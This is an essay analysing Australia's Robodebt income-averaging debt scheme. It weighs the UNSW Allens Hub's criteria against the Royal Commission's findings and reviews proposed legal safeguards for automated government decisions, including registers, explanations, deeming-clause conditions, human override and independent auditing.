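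According to the submission, accountability requires an agency to document who made a decision and what legal power allowed it, and to bear the burden of proof. The Robodebt letters presented the averaged figure as a fact for the recipient to disprove. They cited no power to demand information and did not disclose that a computer had calculated the debt. The submission compares this with *Pintarich*, where the tax office escaped responsibility for a computer-generated letter.

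This criterion comes closest to the legal flaw. If the department had needed to prove each debt, it would have had to ask Leah's employer when she left, and its case against her would have failed. The department would also have lost most of the expected savings, which depended on not paying officers to make such enquiries.

According to the Hub's submission, the appeals system barely worked. At first people could not dispute a debt with staff at a Centrelink office and had to use an online portal that often failed. Many first heard of their debt from a collector, who could neither explain it nor accept an appeal. The authors also wanted the department to handle all appeals in one system so that it could spot patterns.

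The Commission's evidence suggests that a lack of information was not the main problem. Some people reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, then the federal merits review body, and several tribunal members set their debts aside because averaging could not prove them. The department's appeals manager compiled summaries of these cases and sent them to its chief lawyer in April and May 2017. The department corrected the individual debts, did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) makes the similar point that the right to contest a debt helped some individuals while the system stayed in place, and that many people never contested theirs.

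Finally, a beneficial system serves the public and does more than save money. The submission objects that senior officials treated recovering $1.2 billion as a goal in itself, when social policy should help vulnerable people to live well. A minister could reply that recovering overpayments is also a public benefit. The criterion is more useful when it requires agencies to measure harm to people alongside financial results. Agencies would then have counted reports of distress and suicide against the scheme, but ministers and senior officials knew of such reports in 2017 and kept it going.

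### Would meeting the criteria have prevented the harm?

The Hub's submission says the criteria could have "largely mitigated" the harm. Meeting all five would almost certainly have done so, mainly because the department would have had to prove its debts. It is much less clear that adopting the criteria would have made the department meet them. Administrative law and the Social Security Act already bound it, and the submission notes that staff and outside advisers repeatedly raised concerns about the scheme's legality and effects but found no receptive audience. Officials who could ignore a statute could also have ignored design criteria, unless somebody outside the department had the power to enforce them.

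The Hub's submission also admits that "computers are not magic" and that a transparent, traceable system can still carry out an unjust law. Suppose Parliament had amended the Act in 2015, with retrospective effect, so that averaged income counted as proof. The department could then have published its formula, explained every step in its letters and provided a prompt appeal, and a tribunal might still have had to confirm that Leah owed $5,525. Of the five criteria, only public benefit would have given anyone grounds to object. The Commission thought that Parliament and the public would have strongly opposed such an amendment, which may be why nobody proposed one.

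### Was automation the cause?

The Commission blamed automation more than the submission did. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that the initial automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also called the system "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying its rules until a person changed them. But the Commission accepted that automation could produce effective services "when done well", so it did not reject the submission's main idea.

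Several researchers side with the submission. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Adelaide, told the legal magazine LSJ that Robodebt involved no machine learning and that computers merely automated "a really bad decision". He is right that the scheme used no machine learning, only pre-programmed rules. His view that AI would not have made that decision is more doubtful, because a model trained on debts that officials had calculated by averaging could have learned to produce more such debts. In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina compares the scheme to giving a task to an underqualified employee and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do.

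Other diagnoses focus on institutions. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, think the best protection is a strong ethical culture and systems for accountability. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Kereopa-Yorke and others attribute the failure to the lack of an auditable layer of governance between the policy and its execution, with no channel for escalating problems and no published criteria for testing a decision. These accounts fit the evidence about ignored warnings better than a purely technical diagnosis.

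The department used averaging with different amounts of automation, which allows a rough test of whether human involvement helped. In a program that began in July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff processed cases manually but still relied on averaged income when people did not respond. After the public outcry of early 2017, the minister had the department add a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts. The manual step achieved little because staff had to follow the same rule, so those debts had the same legal flaw as before.

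But the older manual system had not produced a disaster on this scale, partly because its officers had time to look for better evidence and partly because they could handle only so many files. Automation removed both safeguards. The expected savings shrank when the online system failed and the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries. If the government had not expected automation to be cheap, it would have had much less reason to pursue hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies.

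The submission is therefore right that people, not computers, made the scheme unlawful, but it goes too far in denying that Robodebt showed the dangers of automation. One danger is that a government can apply a bad rule to a great many people at little cost. The submission nearly concedes this when it says that automating a bad policy spreads it faster and at a larger scale.

Robodebt was also an easy case for the Hub's criteria, because anyone with Leah's payslips and a calculator could find the mistake in her debt. The Hub's submission considers "black box" systems, including machine learning without explanations, very likely to be unsuitable for government decisions. The Commission likewise warned that more sophisticated AI could cause even worse failures and make it harder to work out where they began. If a learned model had overestimated Leah's income, she might not have been able to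 check the result with simple arithmetic.

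## Proposed legal safeguards and what has become of them

The Robodebt submission was one of several in which Hub researchers asked for new legal safeguards. Some of their requests resemble the Royal Commission's recommendations. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under that framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites would explain the automation in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, the Commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

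Similar ideas were already common overseas, so the resemblance alone does not show that the Hub influenced the Commission. But Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that the Commission quoted one passage from the Hub's submission. The passage concerns partial automation with a human making the final decision, which the submission describes as ideal in some cases.

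The government accepted both recommendations but has not carried them out, according to Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament quoted in *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026). The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports 41 public submissions to a consultation that ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The Hub had closed by then. The department's summary lists types of contributor, such as "legal experts", but no names, so it does not show whether former Hub members took part.

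Apart from drafting guidance in March 2026, little followed until July. The government then gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September, Chaney introduced a private member's bill that would create such a framework immediately. The government has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill needs its support to pass.

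### Why the Hub would not define AI

A legislature must decide which systems its safeguards cover, and many governments start by defining artificial intelligence. Hub researchers advised against this in four submissions between 2022 and 2024. They made the argument most fully in UNSW Allens Hub and RegLab's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), written with a research group at the university's business school.

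They mainly argue that the harms people associate with AI rarely depend on one technology. Robodebt used ordinary programmed rules, so a law limited to machine learning would not have applied to it. An organisation can also discriminate by using traditional statistics or stereotypes. Defining a technology makes sense when the technology itself is the problem. Australia, for example, banned particular techniques for cloning humans rather than the existence of human clones, since that would have covered identical twins.

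The researchers applied the argument to the European Union's draft AI law in the UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation* (2022), which Janina Boughey also signed. The draft banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, and the researchers could not see why the ban should apply only to AI. They repeated the argument to a South Australian inquiry in UNSW Allens Hub and RegLab's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). UNSW Allens Hub and UNSW Disability Innovation Institute (2024) recommend rewriting discrimination law to cover decisions by humans, machines or both. The Hub's researchers wanted similar updates to privacy, consumer and administrative law.

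This approach makes it hard to define the scope of some duties. A government that keeps a register of systems, for example, must decide what counts as a system, and "automation" could include a spreadsheet that adds up a pension. Amending several bodies of law may also take longer than passing one AI statute. The Hub's researchers accepted that technology-specific rules suit a few cases, such as mass biometric identification.

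For government decisions, though, the effect on a person is a reasonable boundary, and it will not go out of date when the software changes. Chaney's bill takes this approach. It covers "significant automated administrative action" by federal bodies, according to a machine-written summary by OPAX, a website that tracks parliament.

### A public register

The 2023 Robodebt submission by the Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub proposes a public catalogue of the automation, AI and algorithms that each department uses, with information about their risks and effects. The catalogue would mainly reveal systems that nobody outside the department knows about. Journalists could ask about them, and a welfare lawyer with three clients who had similar letters could find out whether the same program had produced the letters.

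Even this basic information is hard to get. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. iTnews reports that only four disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy on how they used it. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, has had a transparency statement since February 2025, but Carney notes that it identifies only the types of function in which automation might occur.

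Chaney's bill would create a public register, whose value would depend on how much detail agencies had to enter. An entry saying that Robodebt "compares declared income with tax data" would have been true but would not have revealed the averaging. Recommendation 17.1 is stronger on this point because it would let experts examine the rules themselves.

### Impact assessment before use

The Robodebt submission recommends Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment as a starting point. Canadian agencies answer a questionnaire about a planned system, and a higher score brings stricter requirements. The submission also proposes that the Australian government's impact statements for new policies cover effects on people and communities, as well as regulatory and economic effects.

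An assessment can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. An assessor of Robodebt could have asked what would happen to people who did not answer the letter or no longer had their payslips. An assessor of a learned model could compare its error rates between groups. The Hub pointed out in its 2022 and 2023 submissions that discrimination law can discourage such comparisons. Organisations delete sensitive variables because that seems legally safer, but an agency that has deleted disability status from its data cannot check whether it wrongly refuses disabled applicants more often than others.

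Carney doubts that preventive measures can work for mass welfare decisions. Early checks seem more important at Robodebt's scale and speed, because a mistake spreads before anyone can respond. But large automated welfare schemes often begin as savings measures, and Carney thinks political and budget pressures make governments unlikely to announce such a scheme in advance, design it with welfare recipients or try it out first. The most dangerous schemes would therefore tend to escape these protections.

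Robodebt supports Carney in a slightly different way, because the department went ahead despite the poor results of its 2015 pilots. An assessment is of little use if a department can ignore a bad result. Parliament could make a satisfactory assessment a legal condition of using the system, so that a court could set aside decisions made without one. This would answer part of Carney's objection, although a government with enough votes in parliament could exempt its own savings measure.

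Chaney's bill would require risk assessments. A government policy updated in December 2025 already requires agencies to assign responsibility for each use of AI and to act according to its risk, but Carney is doubtful about the policy's monitoring and enforcement.

### A right to an explanation

The Robodebt submission models its proposed right to an explanation on section 23 of New Zealand's Official Information Act, which lets people ask for the reasons for an official decision that affects them. According to the submission, such a right would make agencies design systems that can produce explanations, because it may be impossible to add that ability later.

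A contract can defeat the right if it lets the supplier keep its method secret. UNSW Allens Hub and RegLab would therefore forbid departments to accept confidentiality terms covering crucial parts of a system that makes decisions about people. Carney goes further, arguing that disclosure in welfare should have no exceptions and that a government that cannot find a supplier willing to accept this should build its own system, even if that costs more. Carney's example is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a secret formula that determines how much help an unemployed person gets. There is no public information about its accuracy. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the formula.

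Contributors to the 2024–25 consultation generally favoured exceptions for sensitive information. The case for an exception is strongest for rules that select people for fraud checks, since publishing them could help people avoid selection. It is much weaker for rules that determine people's entitlements, because the law allows people who learn those rules to arrange their affairs so that they qualify.

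From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require agencies and many businesses to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty covers only decisions that could significantly affect people, and it does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a decision about them. When this disclosure was only a proposal, Hub researchers called "mere 'notice'" inadequate in both of their 2023 submissions with the business school. Under such a duty, Leah could have read that Centrelink used income data to calculate overpayments, but she would still not have known that it had spread her wages over the months when she was unemployed.

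Changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, go further by requiring notices to tell people if a computer program made the decision. Carney calls this promising but says its value depends on whether people receive the information early enough, and in a clear enough form, to act on it. Chaney's bill would require both notice and a meaningful explanation.

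### Conditions on deeming provisions

The statutory clauses that treat a computer's output as an official's decision are usually short and broad. The Therapeutic Goods Act, for instance, lets the department head use computer programs for any purpose for which the department head may make decisions. UNSW Allens Hub and RegLab list 18 federal statutes and regulations with similar wording. They propose that these clauses apply only if the system is transparent, can explain its results, and has been sufficiently tested. The conditions would apply to any program, whether or not it used AI.

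Some statutes already refer to whether a system is "functioning correctly", but this wording suits a calculator better than a learned model. If a model decides 100,000 claims and its specification requires 94 per cent accuracy, it can get 6,000 wrong and still meet the specification. The department could then say that the model functioned correctly. Parliament would have to state how many errors it would accept, of what kind, and how the department must find and correct them.

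Of the Hub's proposals, this one would give agencies the strongest incentive to comply. The deeming clause gives an agency's automated decisions legal force, so an agency whose system did not meet the conditions would risk losing that force for every decision the system had made. But if a technical breach invalidated every output, thousands of people might find that their pension approvals had no legal basis. A sensible clause would protect decisions in a person's favour, so that the agency bore the risk rather than the person who had relied on its letter (as Pintarich did).

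Drafting guidance, like that of March 2026, can improve new bills but does not amend clauses already in force. Parliament has also continued to authorise more automation. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that the NDIS bill Parliament passed in August 2026 had been criticised for allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reported that these included exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Edward Santow, who with Lyria Bennett Moses had argued for a right to reasons, said the bill should at least contain much better safeguards against unlawful decisions. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, the aim is to automate specific administrative actions while preserving the role of human officials.

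### Human discretion and appeal

Hub researchers wanted people to remain responsible for the discretionary parts of decisions. The 2022 submission recommends allowing exceptions to rules, involving people in the decision-making process and, in some cases, offering vulnerable applicants a manual alternative. The Robodebt submission accepts that human judgment might come only at the appeal stage.

The 2022 submission gives the example of Britain's Universal Credit, which calculates a benefit from the wages a person receives in each monthly period. If a weekend moves a payday that falls near the end of a period, the person may receive two salaries in one period and none in the next. The system then treats a steady wage as a large rise followed by a complete loss of income. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the government not to make an exception for people in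 this position. The computer was applying the regulations correctly, so checking the code would not have revealed the problem.

Australia's aged care system shows that involving a person in an automated decision can be a weak safeguard. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has set the level of funding older people receive for support at home. Human assessors collected the information but could not override the result, even when the tool reduced support for someone whose health had declined. According to iTnews, the department had received 834 requests for internal review by July 2026. The Senate passed a bill requiring the tool to support professional judgment rather than replace it. The politician Kate Chaney says in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the government has since conceded an override, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". Assessors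 therefore still cannot override the tool in borderline cases, where their judgment is probably most useful.

Chaney's bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments and would require a human override for high-risk uses. To use an override well, officials would need time, evidence the computer has not considered, and some assurance that their managers will not punish them for disagreeing with it. The staff who carried out Robodebt's manual step were not free to disagree with the computer.

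These safeguards cost money, and in routine cases they may add nothing. The Australasian Society for Computers and Law and the UNSW Allens Hub would let agencies automate the easy parts and spend the time saved on the difficult ones. The danger is that a finance department will take the savings instead.

### Testing through Rules as Code

Under the Better Rules approach, a team writes a new law and a computer version of it at the same time. The team can then test the code on invented people to see whether the results match what the policymakers intended. The Robodebt submission recommends this method, along with a public "Policy Twin", a digital version of welfare and tax rules that anyone could use to check a department's results.

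Leah would make a good test case for debt software. Software that applies the law correctly calculates no debt for her, so the Robodebt system would have failed the test. A department can save thousands of such cases and run them again each time Parliament amends the law or a contractor updates the program.

Deciding the correct answer is the hard part, because statutes are often ambiguous. Whoever writes the code has to choose one reading, which a court may later reject. If the program and its tests share the same misunderstanding, every test will pass, so independent lawyers would have to write some of the test cases, particularly those on which the department expected to save money.

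Rules as Code might also change the laws that Parliament makes. Fixed rules are easier to code than discretion, so a team that has to produce working software may start to prefer them. The UNSW Allens Hub warned in 2022 against designing laws for automatic administration at the expense of fairness. Its researchers also supported coding laws as they are drafted, and they did not fully resolve the tension between the two positions. Their insistence on human discretion limits that tension, because a coded statute can mark the point at which the program must stop and send the case to a person.

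### Independent monitoring

The Robodebt submission proposed that someone outside the department oversee the search for patterns in appeals and feedback. If 40 people in one month complain that Centrelink counted wages from a job they had left, the cause is probably in the system rather than in 40 separate files. The 2022 submission argues that the overseer should be independent because the government already had guidelines for automated decisions before Robodebt, and officials did not follow them.

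Complaints are nevertheless a poor sample of mistakes. Carney notes that only about one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the federal tribunal for merits review. At that rate, a fault affecting 10,000 people would produce five tribunal cases, which officials could easily treat as unrelated. The Administrative Review Tribunal can now refer systemic problems to department heads. This reform is useful, but the tribunal still can't identify a problem until it receives a case.

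Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng propose a body that would review individual cases and continually check that systems work as intended. Carney considers this arguably the most effective model so far. Such a body could redo a random sample of decisions by hand, including those nobody had challenged. Ng also argues for controls inside agencies, which can stop a faulty system before it sends any letters. But senior officials can disregard internal warnings, as they did during Robodebt.

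Carney criticises the 2024–25 consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement. Chaney's bill would give the Commonwealth Ombudsman powers to review and audit systems. Officials misled the Ombudsman when he investigated Robodebt, so the office would need technical staff and direct access to code and data as well as the legal power to ask questions.

### Whether procedures can control power

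Zalnieriute objects to relying on safeguards of this general kind, arguing in a chapter of *Money, Power, and AI* (2023) that scholars and regulators have embraced transparency, individual rights and fair procedures without asking whether these measures can tackle power in an automated state. A department could publish its rules, explain every refusal and answer every appeal, yet still depend on the only company able to maintain its software. Better procedures for the public would not reduce that company's power over the department.

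This is a change of emphasis from Zalnieriute's 2019 article with Bennett Moses and Williams, which judged automation by four mostly procedural values. As Carney observes, the chapter concentrates on technology companies' power rather than the state's. Robodebt was a case of state power, because ministers and officials wanted the savings and no supplier forced the scheme on them.

Carney also cites the political scientist Jacob Priergaard, who traces Robodebt partly to the federal budget process. Cabinet required departments to find savings, but the department that delivered welfare did not control welfare policy, so it could save money only by making its services cheaper or by enforcing the rules more strictly. Automated debt collection was expected to do both. The Royal Commission's recommendations did not substantially change those pressures.

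The objection is a good reason not to expect too much from registers and explanations, but a weaker reason to doubt procedures in general. The duty to prove each debt is procedural, and Robodebt would hardly have been worth running if the government had met that duty. Safeguards limit power most when they make an unlawful scheme expensive or impossible to run. The Hub's proposals for conditional deeming clauses and outside oversight could do this if Parliament gave them legal force.

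### The restarted welfare penalties

In October 2026, after a pause, the government restarted automated welfare penalties under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which can cause unemployed people to lose payments if they miss appointments or other obligations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that officials could choose whether to cancel a person's payment, but the software kept cancelling payments as before. Carney cites an August 2025 report in which the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the employment department for failing to bring its automated suspensions and cancellations into line with the law. In December 2025, the department promised that public servants would always be involved in decisions to impose penalties.

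Suppose Tom misses an appointment because he is in hospital, and the system recommends cancelling his payment. A public register would let him find out that the department uses such a system, and the new privacy duty might let him find out what information it uses, but neither would restore his income. An explanation would help more, provided he received it before the money stopped and it showed that the department did not know he was in hospital.

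Testing would have been the best protection against the earlier failure. When Parliament gave officials a choice, the expected result for a test case like Tom's should have changed from "cancel" to "send to an official", and the old software would have failed that test. A conditional deeming clause would have given the department a strong reason to run the test, since its cancellations might have had no legal effect if it didn't.

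The department's promise of human involvement could protect Tom, but only if the official can see why he missed the appointment and has time to consider it. An official who must clear 200 recommendations in a day will probably approve nearly all of them. An outside auditor could detect this by checking how often officials disagree with the system and reviewing a sample of penalties that nobody appealed.
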